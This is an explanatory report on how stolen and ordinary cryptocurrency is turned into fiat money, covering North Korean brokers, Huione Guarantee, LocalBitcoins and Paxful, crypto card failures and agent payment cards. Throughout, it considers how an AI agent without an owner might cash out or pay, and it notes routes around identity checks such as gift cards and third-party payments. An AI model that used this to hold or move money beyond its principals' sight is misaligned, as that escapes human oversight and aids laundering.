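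These numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A coin can be both traceable and laundered if it has passed through several swaps and an analyst has followed it. "Gone dark" means that analysts lost the trail, and the owner may still be holding the coins. None of the figures is an estimate of how much became fiat money. That amount may matter most to North Korea, but analysts can't work it out from the blockchain, because the sale to a broker looks like any other transfer and the bank payment isn't recorded there.

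*ABF-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that trace stolen coins, runs into the same limit. It follows the Bybit money for 90 days across the Ethereum and Bitcoin blockchains and turns the result into 33 published tasks. A trail normally ends where coins enter a mixing service or a custodian, a company that holds coins for its customers. The tasks identify 20 of the custodians and leave the AI system to recognize the others. There are 113 links to the custodians it has to recognize, nearly three times as many as to the identified ones. The number of links doesn't show how much of the money reached custodians, but it does show that many trails lead to businesses with customer accounts, whose own files record what happens next.

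Some cryptocurrency exchanges keep brokers as customers. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian launderer who specialized in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons program had an account at the exchange HTX. In November 2026, FinCEN ordered US financial institutions not to process transfers to an exchange based in the Seychelles. *US blacklists Seychelles-based crypto exchange over North Korean laundering* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the exchange had handled at least $16.7 billion in transactions linked to crime, including North Korean laundering.

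The Binance attackers moved most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to the TRM Labs analysis in Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that more than $2.7 billion was frozen by 12 November. That is about 42 percent of the stolen money, compared with less than 4 percent for Bybit. Much of the difference is because the Binance haul included billions of dollars in stablecoins, while the Bybit haul was ether and related tokens. On 23 November the Justice Department asked a court for permanent control of $1.17 billion of the frozen funds (Reddy, 2026, *US seeks forfeiture of $1B in Binance crypto*).

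That leaves well over $3 billion that North Korea may still be able to sell. Tian and Li together handled about $10 million a month. At that rate, selling the Bybit coins would take twelve years, and selling the unfrozen Binance coins would take another thirty. To sell this much, North Korea needs many brokers and has to find them among strangers.

### Huione Guarantee

OTC brokers advertised on Huione Guarantee, a marketplace owned by Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Cambodia. From 2021 the marketplace ran thousands of Chinese-language groups and channels on the messaging app Telegram. Some of the independent merchants there sold stolen personal data or equipment for online fraud, but many were in effect OTC brokers, who offered to swap USDT for money in a bank account or the other way round. Elliptic, a blockchain analysis firm, estimated that the market had handled more than $27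 billion across every kind of sale by the time it closed.

The "guarantee" was Huione's own service. Huione took a deposit from each merchant and held the customer's payment until the merchant had delivered, so neither had to trust the other to go first. Other criminal markets do the same on a smaller scale. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studies the forum exploit.in, where sellers offer software that hides malware from virus scanners. Moderators close the threads of sellers who break the rules and reopen them only after the seller pays a deposit of $500 to $1,500 in cryptocurrency. A guarantor holds the buyer's money and rules on disputes, and buyers are more willing to deal with unfamiliar sellers when a guarantor is involved. The researchers regard these arrangements as a substitute for contract law.

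A guarantor lets strangers trade, but both sides have to trust it, and it concentrates many criminals' business in one place. In May 2025 FinCEN named Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to cut it off from US banks, finalizing the rule in October. FinCEN found that the group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. North Korea's known share was under 1 percent. The brokers earned most of their money from other customers, especially online fraudsters, and North Korea could use a market it did not have to build.

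Telegram did more immediate damage in mid-May 2025, when it removed Huione Guarantee's channels and the market announced that it was closing. Within weeks, merchants and customers moved to Tudou Guarantee, a similar market in which Huione had already bought a 30 percent stake. In January 2026 Elliptic reported that Tudou was also winding down its Telegram business. Xinbi Guarantee, another Chinese-language market of the same type, was still operating then. The brokers therefore lost a meeting place twice in under a year, and probably some deposits, but the closures didn't take away the bank accounts, because those belonged to the merchants.

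### Trust, contacts and price

A transaction through a broker still involves banks. Tian's bank received 491 deposits, and front companies with bank accounts paid for Sim's tobacco. The holder of the coins can do without an account only by paying someone who has one and may lose it. If the broker's bank has questions, it asks the broker, and what it can learn about the client depends on what the broker knows.

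Brokers might need to know very little about the people they deal with. Prosecutors could describe Chen only as the unknown user of an account name, yet Chen took orders from Sim and recruited two brokers. They apparently did business worth large sums by exchanging messages, without all needing to know each other's legal names. Software can send messages too, but Sim had a state behind him that would keep coming back with more coins, which gave brokers a good reason not to cheat him. A broker has less reason to be honest with a new client who has one small balance and no contacts in Dandong, since the broker can keep the coins and lose only a customer who might never have returned.

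Prosecutors separately charged Wu, who allegedly converted millions for Lazarus Group, with making more than 1,500 unlicensed trades for US customers. The trades totaled over $800,000, or around $530 each on average. A broker who serves North Korea may thus be willing to change a few hundred dollars for a stranger, at least on an exchange where such trades are routine. There is better evidence on the cost of trades of this size between individuals.

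The court papers don't give the price of large, suspect trades. The 2020 indictment mentions "a fee" but no rate, and Treasury's two notices don't give one either. Tian and Li traded $100.8 million and $67 million reached their banks, but the difference can't be treated as their cut, because the two men also sent coins to each other, sold some for gift cards, and may have passed others on without changing them into yuan.

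Merchants on Chinese-language markets advertise discounts on "black U", slang for USDT from crime. These advertisements are probably the best public evidence on price, but they show only asking prices, and some of the advertisers intend to steal the coins. The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how prices should differ between clients. If the Binance coins had a 40 percent chance of being frozen, no sensible broker would pay more than $60 for $100 of them. Coins earned by selling a service, and not reported stolen, carry almost no risk of a freeze. Their holder should be able to sell them for close to the market price, and would mostly be paying to use the broker's bank account.

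## LocalBitcoins and Paxful: selling person to person

LocalBitcoins and Paxful, both now closed, were once the two largest peer-to-peer bitcoin markets. *Decrypting New Age International Capital Flows* (Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2023) uses data on more than 128 million trades made on the two sites between March 2017 and May 2022. The trades were worth $19 billion in total, an average of $148 each. An AI agent with a small balance to cash out would want a trade of about that size, and for several years Paxful would have arranged one without asking for a passport.

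### One trade, step by step

The seller first deposits bitcoin in an account on the site. They then post an offer with a price and the forms of payment they accept, or answer a buyer's offer. Once the two agree, the site holds the coins in escrow until both sides confirm the payment. The buyer pays the seller outside the site, for example by bank transfer. When the seller confirms that the money has arrived, the site credits the coins to the buyer's account. If the two disagree about whether the buyer paid, the site investigates before it releases the coins.

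Both traders therefore depend on the site. At Paxful, a trust company looked after the escrow wallet from March 2016, but Paxful kept the secret key and ordered each release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). The site also has the only full record of the trade, because it moves the coins between customers in its own books. The blockchain shows only deposits to and withdrawals from the site.

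Escrow protects against a trader who never delivers, but it offers much less protection against a payment that is later reversed. If the buyer paid from a hacked account, the bank or payment app may take the money back days later, when the coins are already gone. An agent cashing out would be the seller, who bears that risk.

LocalBitcoins charged 1 percent of the amount in escrow. Paxful earned $29.7 million in revenue on nearly $3 billion of trades between January 2017 and September 2019, which is also about 1 percent. On a $148 trade, the fee comes to roughly $1.50, on top of whatever margin the other trader has built into the price.

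### LocalBitcoins and its identity checks

Jeremias Kangas launched LocalBitcoins in Helsinki in June 2012 to help people find someone nearby to trade with, often in person. The site held customers' bitcoin but never their fiat money. Graf von Luckner and colleagues point out that this let it avoid the national banking rules that restrict most exchanges and serve many countries at once. In 2017 it handled about $100 million a week, according to Kitco's *End of an era* (2023).

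In June 2019 LocalBitcoins stopped allowing cash trades and announced compulsory identity checks. Bitcoin Magazine's *LocalBitcoins’ New KYC Rules Raise Privacy Concerns* (2019) gives 1 September as the starting date. Cavicchioli's *LocalBitcoins* (2019) gives 1 October and reports that weekly volume then fell from more than 6,000 bitcoin to about 4,500. In dollars it fell from over $60 million to under $40 million, partly because bitcoin's price also fell.

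Cavicchioli took this as a sign of how much users valued anonymity. But he compared three weeks with the week before the deadline, when people may have been rushing to trade. CoinDesk's *LocalBitcoins' Volume Holds Steady Despite Stricter Compliance Procedures* (2020) looked at a full year and found volume down 27 percent, a smaller fall than at the exchanges Coinbase and OKEx. Those two are a poor comparison, though, because both had grown several times over since January 2020, while LocalBitcoins had grown by about 40 percent. The checks probably drove some customers away, but not nearly enough to close the site.

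By the winter of 2022–23 weekly volume had fallen to between $5 million and $7 million. LocalBitcoins stopped trading on 16 February 2023 and gave customers a year to withdraw their coins. In its closing notice, reprinted in No BS Bitcoin's *P2P Exchange 'LocalBitcoins' Shutting Down After Over a Decade of Operation*, the company blamed a "very cold crypto-winter", meaning a long slump in the market.

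The checks were also less compulsory than they sounded. The amount of information LocalBitcoins asked for depended on how much a customer traded or transferred in a year, according to *Seuraamusmaksun määrääminen* (2025), a decision by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta.

| Yearly volume | What the customer had to provide |
|---|---|
| Under €1,000 | Name, country, email address, phone number, expected volume and any political connections |
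| €1,000 to €20,000 | Also a postal address, details of employment, a reason for using the site, an identity document and a photograph |
| €20,000 to €200,000 | Also income, wealth, the source of the money and a document showing the address |
| Over €200,000 | Also a video check, a trading plan and a review by staff |

LocalBitcoins didn't verify the identity of most people in the lowest group. The regulator counted 155,177 such customers between November 2019 and June 2022, and fined the company €500,000. The name was blank in 201 of the group's records. LocalBitcoins replied that these were occasional customers whom it had no duty to verify, and that the regulator had known about the arrangement since 2019. An official at the regulator had indeed written that year that light checks for this group sounded sufficient, but had understood that these customers could only buy bitcoin and would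 have to take it elsewhere. In fact, they could keep it on the site and sell it again. The company could still appeal when FIN-FSA's *Penalty payment of EUR 500,000 to LocalBitcoins Oy for failures to comply* (2025) announced the fine in English.

This gap would have been of little use to an agent, because customers in the lowest group couldn't deposit bitcoin from outside. They could sell only what they had bought on LocalBitcoins, so the light checks helped only people who came with fiat money. Someone who had earned bitcoin elsewhere needed an identity document and a photograph to sell even $20 of it.

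### Paxful

Mohamed Azab Youssef and Artur Schaback founded Paxful in July 2015, and for years they treated its lack of customer checks as a selling point. Paxful admitted in its plea agreement that it had advertised "buying without ID" and that Schaback had told a prospective customer in 2017 that trades were "instant and anonymous". Undercover agents in California opened accounts with only an account name and an email address. One agent, trading as "Therealpureheroin", sold bitcoin in October 2019 after saying in the site's chat that he sold heroin on the dark net.

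Paxful itself, however, couldn't avoid identity checks. It needed accounts at financial institutions, which asked how it prevented money laundering. In August 2016, Youssef sent one of them a policy that was essentially a copy of a university's and that Paxful wasn't following.

The company had no anti-money-laundering program until February 2019, and the one it then adopted checked only customers whose activity exceeded $1,500, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Imposes $3.5 Million Civil Penalty Against Paxful for BSA Violations* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order. The Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers whose coins Tian and Li sold, carried out thousands of trades on Paxful. As late as December 2020, Youssef rejected his compliance chief's proposal to identify every new customer in a market with a high risk of fraud, and let them trade up to $1,000 before identifying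 themselves.

Paxful also sought business from Backpage, a US website for advertising prostitution that could no longer take card payments. Advertisers could buy bitcoin on Paxful, for example with a gift card, and use it to pay Backpage. Paxful built a payment button for the site, and nearly $15 million of bitcoin went from Paxful to Backpage between December 2015 and September 2016. These customers had the opposite problem from an agent's, because they had ordinary money and needed bitcoin.

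Paxful's parent company pleaded guilty to three conspiracies: failing to maintain an effective program against money laundering, running an unlicensed money transmitting business that knowingly moved criminal funds, and promoting illegal prostitution across state lines. Schaback had pleaded guilty to a related conspiracy in July 2024. The company agreed the appropriate criminal penalty was $112.5 million, but prosecutors concluded it could pay no more than $4 million. A court imposed that amount on 10 February 2026 (the IRS's *Virtual asset trading platform sentenced for violating the travel act* (2026)).

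FinCEN separately imposed a $3.5 million civil penalty on Paxful for failing to register, maintain an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity. According to RegReport's *FinCEN says virtual currency trading platform facilitated suspicious activity* (2025), FinCEN agreed to count $1.75 million paid to the Justice Department toward this penalty. If that money is part of the $4 million, Paxful owes $5.75 million in all, about a fifth of what it earned from trades between January 2017 and September 2019.

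Paxful had already stopped operating and was asking customers to withdraw their funds when FinCEN announced its penalty in December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *FinCEN Assesses Penalty Against Paxful for “Willfully” Facilitating Suspicious Activity* (2025). AML Intelligence (2025) reported that the company gave the "unsustainable operational costs" of fixing its compliance problems as one reason for closing.

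### How the seller gets paid

A seller without identity documents could once sign up for Paxful, but still needed somewhere to receive the payment. Bank transfers require a bank account, and most payment apps require an account linked to one. A bank could therefore still identify the seller, even when Paxful had not asked for a name.

Gift cards were the main way around this. Paxful advertised more than 400 payment methods, but the most popular between May 2015 and December 2019 were iTunes and Amazon cards. Like the Bitfinex couple's Walmart card, these could be spent without a bank account. Somebody had still bought the card with ordinary money, but that payment happened earlier, either in a name other than the crypto seller's or in cash at a shop.

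The seller also has to trust the card's code. Its previous owner may have spent the balance, or the retailer may cancel a card bought with a stolen credit card. If one code in five were worthless, a seller would need $125 of cards for every $100 of bitcoin to break even, so an offer that looks generous may only make up for the bad codes.

Graf von Luckner and colleagues note that the seller can also ask the buyer to pay someone else, such as a relative or a supplier, so the seller doesn't need an account. In one of their examples, an Argentine buys a painting from a New York gallery by exchanging pesos for bitcoin and then bitcoin for dollars. Sim's brokers paid for North Korea's tobacco in much the same way, but used front companies instead of strangers. However, the supplier receives money from someone who isn't its customer, and the bitcoin buyer learns what the payment was for.

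Selling for cash doesn't require a bank account, but an agent would have to hire someone to collect the money, and that person could keep it. LocalBitcoins began with in-person meetings, but it told CoinDesk that cash made up less than 0.5 percent of trades before the ban. The true share was probably higher, because people who found each other on the site could meet for a large trade without recording it there, which saved them the fee.

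Regular dealers who trade in cash are still subject to the law. In April 2019 FinCEN brought its first case against a peer-to-peer exchanger, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FinCEN Announces First Enforcement Action Against Peer-to-Peer Virtual Currency Exchange*. The dealer had not registered as a money business or filed currency transaction reports, which such businesses in the US must file for cash transactions above $10,000.

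### Remittances, capital controls and fraud

LocalBitcoins said its purpose was to serve "people who have limited access to financial services". The best evidence that such markets met a real need comes from Graf von Luckner and colleagues, who matched trades by size. The sites recorded each trade to eight decimal places of a bitcoin. If someone buys 0.01851507 bitcoin with pesos and someone sells exactly 0.01851507 for dollars shortly afterwards, the two trades are probably one person moving money. They estimated that at least 11 percent of all trades were part of such a transfer, and that in nearly 90 percent of the matches the parties were in different countries.

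The 11 percent is a deliberately low estimate, since it misses anyone who waited a day or sold a slightly different amount. *Global and local drivers of Bitcoin trading vis-à-vis fiat currencies* (Di Casola, 2024) provides consistent evidence from LocalBitcoins and Paxful data covering 44 currencies. In emerging and developing economies, trading rose after shocks that weakened the local currency.

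These findings show people sending money home, escaping a falling currency or getting around limits on taking money abroad, which their governments may regard as an offense. Many presumably had bank accounts, because bank transfer was one of the usual ways to pay. The markets therefore helped people whose banks wouldn't do what they wanted, which is slightly different from what LocalBitcoins claimed. It is harder to tell how many users had no bank account.

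The evidence of fraud is just as solid. FinCEN linked Paxful to more than $500 million in suspicious activity, including ransomware payments and the financial exploitation of elderly people. That is a small part of the more than $10 billion that customers moved into and out of Paxful, but the true amount could be much larger because the company barely monitored its trades for years. Gift cards made the problem worse because a fraudster who persuades a victim to read out a card's code can swap it for bitcoin within minutes, leaving the bitcoin seller with the victim's card.

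### What remains of the trade

Large exchanges, including Binance, now run their own peer-to-peer markets. Trades work the same way, with offers, escrow and a payment outside the site, but Binance requires customers to pass an identity check first. That check would stop an agent before it found a buyer.

The size of this trade in 2025 and 2026 is unclear. Researchers could count trades on LocalBitcoins and Paxful because both sites published them through data feeds, but the feeds ended when the sites closed. Outsiders can't reconstruct the total from the blockchain, because trades inside a big exchange don't appear there individually.

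The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses "peer-to-peer" more narrowly. In its 2021 guidance on virtual assets, the term means a transfer that involves no regulated company, such as a payment between two self-held wallets. FATF's standards impose duties on companies, so they don't directly cover these transfers, although FATF considers them a risk that governments should watch. A site that holds customers' coins in escrow counts as a company with duties.

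In its dispute with the Finnish regulator, LocalBitcoins cited FATF's €1,000 threshold for checking occasional customers and its advice that poorer countries and refugees might need lighter checks. The regulator answered that people who opened an account, accepted the terms and could leave bitcoin there indefinitely had a lasting relationship with the company. They were therefore not occasional customers, and LocalBitcoins had to verify their identities however little they traded.

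## Crypto debit cards and the failures of 2018 and 2020

People who sold bitcoin on LocalBitcoins or Paxful usually needed an account to receive the money. A crypto debit card handles the sale and provides the account, and it lets cardholders buy from far more merchants than accept cryptocurrency directly. But each card depends on several companies continuing to work together. In January 2018 and June 2020, a company that several card brands relied on dropped out, and their cards stopped working at the same time.

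### From tap to settlement

Suppose a customer taps a card linked to a stablecoin wallet to pay $40 for groceries. The issuer, a bank or licensed payment company that belongs to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, owes the network the money. A program manager runs the card for the issuer and handles the cryptocurrency. The brand on the front may belong to another company, such as the maker of a wallet app. The payment goes through four steps.

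1. The shop's terminal contacts the shop's bank, which sends the request through the card network to the issuer.
2. The program manager checks the customer's wallet and reserves $40 of stablecoins. The issuer approves the payment, and the customer leaves with the groceries.
3. The program manager sells the stablecoins for dollars, and the issuer pays the network.
4. The network pays the shop's bank, which credits the shop.

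The coins can change into dollars at three points. With many older prepaid cards, the company sold the coins when the customer topped up the card, so the card held ordinary money before the customer used it in a shop. In the grocery example, the sale follows the purchase. Visa also lets some issuers pay it in USDC, which a company working for Visa then converts to dollars. According to *Stablecoin Payments at Scale*, a report by the blockchain data firm Artemis, Visa and Mastercard don't accept USDT for settlement, but people can still spend it by card because the program manager sells it first.

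Customers go through identity checks when they apply for the card. They may send their documents to the brand or the program manager, but Artemis describes compliance as mainly the issuing bank's job. The issuer also has to pay the network every day, often before it has collected from cardholders. If the issuer leaves the network or a regulator stops it, the card stops working even though the customer's coins are still there.

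### WaveCrest, January 2018

WaveCrest, a company in Gibraltar, issued prepaid Visa cards for the cryptocurrency brand BitPay and, according to Electronic Payments International, for Bitwala, Cryptopay, Wirex and TenX. On 5 January 2018, Visa ended WaveCrest's membership and the cards stopped working. Visa blamed "continued non-compliance with our operating rules" but declined to say which rules, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle's *Visa cuts off Gib-based digital payment company*.

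Wirex said the closure affected about 500,000 of its nearly one million customers. Bank Innovation (2018) reported that Wirex co-founder Dmitry Lazarichev said the cards had "shut down in a second" and that he had since received thousands of calls from frantic customers. The Next Web quoted a cardholder on vacation whose hotel had canceled a booking because the card no longer worked.

Customers could no longer use the money on their cards, but apparently they didn't lose it. WaveCrest's chief executive, Brent Almeida, said that the company had to set aside enough to cover every balance and that customers could get their money back "through other channels". BitPay promised to refund balances and recent card fees, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Debit Card Providers Hit After Visa Cuts Ties With Issuer* (2018). Finance Magnates' *Visa Cuts Off Services to Several Bitcoin Payment Cards* reported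 that Cryptopay also promised to return its customers' card balances. These promises were made right after the closure, so they don't show how long refunds took or whether every customer got one.

The WaveCrest cards had no return date because Visa was closing the programs. Customers who still wanted a card had to wait for their brand to find a new issuer. Wirex had already spent months looking for one.

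Visa said it had other approved cards funded by converted cryptocurrency and that these would continue. Imran Khan, Wirex's head of communications, said that he "fully supported" the decision and wasn't surprised by it, although he would have liked some warning. Both statements suggest that Visa's problem was with WaveCrest rather than with cryptocurrency in general. Visa never named the broken rules, so it isn't clear whether they had anything to do with cryptocurrency or customer identity checks.

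### Wirecard, June 2020

According to CoinGeek, by 2020 TenX and Cryptopay had cards from a different issuer, Wirecard Card Solutions, which also issued cards for the larger brand Crypto.com. The issuer was the British arm of Wirecard AG, then one of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. On 18 June 2020, Wirecard AG's auditor said it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion on the company's books existed. Wirecard AG filed for insolvency a week later.

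The next day, 26 June, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ordered the British arm to stop all regulated business and not to dispose of any funds. The order stopped the crypto cards and others unrelated to cryptocurrency. Some people received welfare benefits on cards from the Pockit brand, and the UK's benefits department, DWP (2020), had to tell them when they could use their cards again.

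The freeze lasted less than four days. It ended at 12:01 a.m. on 30 June, according to the FCA's *Wirecard can resume regulated activity* (2020). Visa's *Statement on Wirecard Card Solutions Ltd* (2020) confirms that Visa began approving payments again that day. Crypto.com and TenX cards were soon working, according to The Block's *UK regulator lifts suspension on Wirecard subsidiary* (2020). FinTech Futures' *FCA lifts restrictions on Wirecard Card Solutions* reported Wirecard's warning that some other card programs might take longer.

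The balances were electronic money, which British deposit insurance doesn't cover. Instead, the issuer had to keep customers' money in bank accounts separate from its own, so that it could return the money if it failed. The FCA said it imposed the freeze to protect those accounts. The freeze did protect them, but it also kept customers from buying food with their money over a weekend.

The reprieve ended on 28 August, when Wirecard's British arm said it would wind down its business, which meant finding alternatives for its card brands, according to the FCA's *Wirecard has announced that it is winding-down its business*. TenX and Cryptopay therefore lost two issuers in under three years, the first because of a decision by Visa and the second because of an accounting scandal in Germany.

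Bitcoin and ether worked normally throughout both failures. Customers who had already sold coins to load a prepaid card were worse off than those who had kept the same coins in their own wallets and could look for another way to sell them. Cards that sell coins only when the customer makes a purchase reduce the amount that can get stuck, but they still stop working if the issuer stops operating.

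An AI agent that paid for its server by card might well survive a four-day freeze, since a hosting company may wait a few days for a late payment. A closure like WaveCrest's would be much harder to survive, because the agent would need a new card and the refund would go to the person named on the old one.

### Stablecoin-linked cards in 2026

The business has grown a great deal since Wirecard failed. In its fiscal second quarter of 2026, Visa had more than 160 programs for stablecoin-linked cards, and payments on them had grown nearly 200 percent in a year. By late October it had more than 225, according to Whale Alert's *Visa says annualized stablecoin settlement tops $25B* (2026).

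Estimates of how much people spend differ by more than a factor of three, mostly because they count different cards over different periods.

| Source | What it counts | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Stablecoin-linked Visa cards, all of 2025 | About $5.2 billion |
| Artemis | All crypto cards, late 2025 | Over $1.5 billion a month, or $18 billion a year |
| Inco's *Exploring the Crypto Card Boom* | Crypto cards, 2026 | Over $1.1 billion a month, or about $13 billion a year |

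Visa's figure is the narrowest, and Visa has the payment records for its own cards. The two outside estimates are harder to reconcile, because Inco's monthly figure for 2026 is lower than Artemis's for late 2025, although everyone agrees the market is growing. Inco counts over 11 million payments a month, so the average payment is around $100, which is closer to a weekly grocery bill than to the cent or so that software might pay for a database query.

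The $25 billion in Whale Alert's headline is the yearly rate at which companies settle with Visa in stablecoins, not the amount cardholders spend.

The growth rates also make the cards look newer than they are. Visa's *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* shows that payments on crypto cards peaked in 2022, before the collapse of the cryptocurrency Terra Luna, and had only come near that peak again by the end of 2025. Artemis begins its count in early 2023, near the low point, when spending was about $100 million a month. Much of the rise since then is probably a recovery, though stablecoins play a larger part than before and Asia Pacific has overtaken Europe and North America. Visa's $5.2 billion in crypto card payments was 0.04 percent of all its payments in 2025.

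Artemis thinks cards will remain the main way to spend stablecoins, because shops have little reason to accept the coins directly. A typical Western shopper already has a card that works everywhere, and paying directly with stablecoins offers no exclusive goods and solves no problem that cards don't. This argument seems right for the typical shopper but applies less well to a customer who can't get a card. Artemis has since worked on a Visa-funded report about payments made by software.

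Many brands still share an issuer. Rain, a Visa member that issues cards for other companies, provides the memberships behind Karta, Moto and Xplace, three card programs described in a Visa article about their financing. If Visa expelled Rain as it expelled WaveCrest, all three would need a new issuer. Visa says that Rain has met every daily payment under its credit line since August 2023. That is a good sign about Rain's cash, but a similar record wouldn't have revealed either of the earlier problems, since Visa removed WaveCrest for breaking rules and the trouble at Wirecard started in the parent company.

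### When a prepaid card needs a name

US and EU law both let issuers provide some prepaid cards without identifying the holder. The limits are low, and the conditions exclude most cards that someone could keep refilling with cryptocurrency.

In the United States, the rules depend partly on whether a bank issues the card. Under 2016 guidance from bank supervisors and FinCEN, a general-purpose card from a bank usually creates an account if the holder can reload it or borrow on it. The bank must then collect the cardholder's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. It must do this even if a program manager runs the card and keeps all cardholders' money in one pooled account. A simple card that can't be reloaded usually doesn't create an account.

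A separate FinCEN rule from 2011 covers prepaid programs run by companies other than banks, and exempts some small ones. In the EU, a directive on money laundering allows countries to exempt low-value cards. A stricter EU regulation, which will also forbid anonymous accounts at crypto companies, replaces this exemption on 10 July 2027.

| Law | Value limit for the exemption | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
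| US, card for one retailer or a defined group | $2,000 on any day | Works only with those sellers |
| US, general-purpose card from a non-bank program | $1,000 held, loaded, spent or withdrawn on any day | No use abroad, no transfers between cardholders, no top-ups from sources other than banks and similar institutions |
| EU, until July 2027 | €150 stored, and €50 for each online payment or cash withdrawal | No reloading, unless the card works only in one country and has a monthly limit of €150; only for goods and services; the issuer watches for suspicious use |
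| EU, from July 2027 | €150 stored | No reloading, no exchange for cash or cryptocurrency, and the supervisor must allow the exemption |

The Bitfinex couple's $500 Walmart card was well below the American exemption limit for single-retailer cards. The company that sold it still checked Lichtenstein's identity, so a seller may ask for identification even when a card is exempt.

A reloadable crypto card would usually fail the conditions for general-purpose cards. In the US, topping it up from a crypto company would break the condition on where the money comes from, unless that company were a bank. In Europe, the €50 limit on online payments rules out many purchases an agent might want to make, such as renting a powerful server for a month. The card exemption also doesn't cover the company that buys the coins, which still has to identify its customers.

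### Cards for AI agents

Card networks have started to let AI agents use cards, but the cards still belong to people. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says the wallet will first be available through the company's "dots" agents to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. Subscribers must be at least 18 and have an eligible card from a US issuer, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

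The user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then creates a payment token, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card's details.

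This lets an agent buy from ordinary online shops that take cards, most of which would not accept stablecoins. The user also keeps the card's protection in eligible disputes, such as those over defective products. This is an advantage over Stripe's stablecoin payments, which are final. If an agent sent money to the wrong place by card, the user and the bank could try to get it back.

The drawback is that every purchase is tied to a verified adult. Each approval also records what the user allowed the agent to buy, with more detail than most banks have on a card payment. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually leave purchases entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, categories or time. Users would then no longer approve each purchase, but the agent would still pay with their card.

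Other products for agents, such as Stripe's card payments, also rely on a customer's card. In its partnership with OpenAI, announced in June 2026, Visa ties each token to a specific agent and use, so software can't use the token as a general-purpose card. By late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners with live systems and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

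Banks have a practical reason to want a person behind each agent. Fortune (2026) reported that they worry customers will deny authorizing what their agents bought, which would leave somebody to bear the loss. Visa acknowledges that it isn't obvious who should be responsible for an agent's bad purchase, and lists the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer and the shop as possibilities. If an agent had no owner, there would be no user to hold responsible, and the user is the only one of the four with a card to charge.

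Someone could presumably fund such purchases with cryptocurrency by adding a stablecoin-linked card, if OpenAI counted it as eligible. This would help a person who keeps savings in USDC and wants an agent to shop for them. It wouldn't help an agent acting alone, because the stablecoin card also has a verified holder.

Sellers may also refuse an agent that has a card. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said the week of OpenAI's launch that it would block them from booking tickets. OpenAI warns that other sites may block agents by accident, or that fraud systems may cancel legitimate orders.

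Some sellers refuse certain types of card no matter who uses them. OpenAI doesn't accept prepaid cards for API credits, which customers buy in advance so their software can use its models. Many crypto cards are prepaid, so an AI agent using a borrowed one might be able to pay for a hotel room but not for the model it runs on.

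## El Salvador and the shops that take bitcoin

Crypto cards work in ordinary shops because the shops don't have to handle cryptocurrency. In September 2021, El Salvador instead began requiring businesses to accept bitcoin itself, the strongest push by any country to get people to spend cryptocurrency directly. The country already used the US dollar as its currency, and about 70 percent of adults had no bank account. President Nayib Bukele said bitcoin would bring these people into the financial system and make it cheaper for Salvadorans abroad to send money home.

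### The law and the wallet

Article 7 of the Bitcoin Law required every business to accept bitcoin from any customer who offered it, but companies that lacked the technology were exempt, according to *Bitcoin and Financial Inclusion* (Kapsoli and Ponce, 2025), a paper written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2023. Kapsoli and Ponce found no evidence that the authorities were enforcing the rule or punishing businesses that ignored it.

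The government also made acceptance easier by launching Chivo Wallet, a phone app that held both bitcoin and dollars. A shop could keep its prices in dollars while the app worked out the bitcoin amount at the current rate. The shop could then change the bitcoin into dollars for free, with the state in effect covering all the fees and a $150 million public trust fund backing the exchange.

Chivo kept its users' private keys, and only registered Salvadorans could sign up. But the app could receive bitcoin from other wallets, so a foreigner could presumably pay a shop that used Chivo from a self-held wallet, without registering.

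Citizens who downloaded the Chivo app received $30 in bitcoin, nearly four days' pay for a farm worker on the minimum wage. They couldn't withdraw the bonus as cash without first sending it to another user, because the government wanted them to spend it. Drivers who paid with Chivo also got 20 cents off a gallon of fuel, and later 30.

### Who kept using it

The government published very little about the results, so the economists Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten collected their own data for *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* (2022). Interviewers from the polling firm CID-Gallup visited 1,800 households across the country in February 2022. They went in person because a phone or internet survey would have missed the people least able to use the wallet. The sample closely matched the adult population by age, sex, education and district.

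Just over half of the adults had tried to download Chivo, mostly for the $30 bonus. Only 20 percent kept using it after spending the bonus, and fewer than 10 percent kept using it to pay or receive bitcoin. Forty percent of downloads took place in the first month, and almost none in 2022.

The people who kept using Chivo didn't use it much either. In a typical month, the median active user made one payment in dollars and none in bitcoin. Alvarez and colleagues cite a figure from Chivo's developer that works out to between one and three transactions a day for every thousand adults. In several other countries, the median person makes more than one payment a day across all payment methods.

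The Chivo wallet was supposed to help people without bank accounts. Yet among people who had heard of it, those without an account were 11 percentage points less likely to try downloading it than those with one. The most likely to keep using it were young, educated men with bank accounts, who already had other ways to pay.

People who hadn't downloaded the app most often told interviewers that they preferred cash, followed by distrust of the system or of bitcoin. More than half said they didn't use bitcoin mainly because they didn't understand or trust it. Fewer than 10 percent mentioned its changing price, but Kapsoli and Ponce treat the price swings as a fundamental reason why bitcoin failed as everyday money. Both could be right, since people who hold bitcoin for only a few minutes have little reason to complain about its price.

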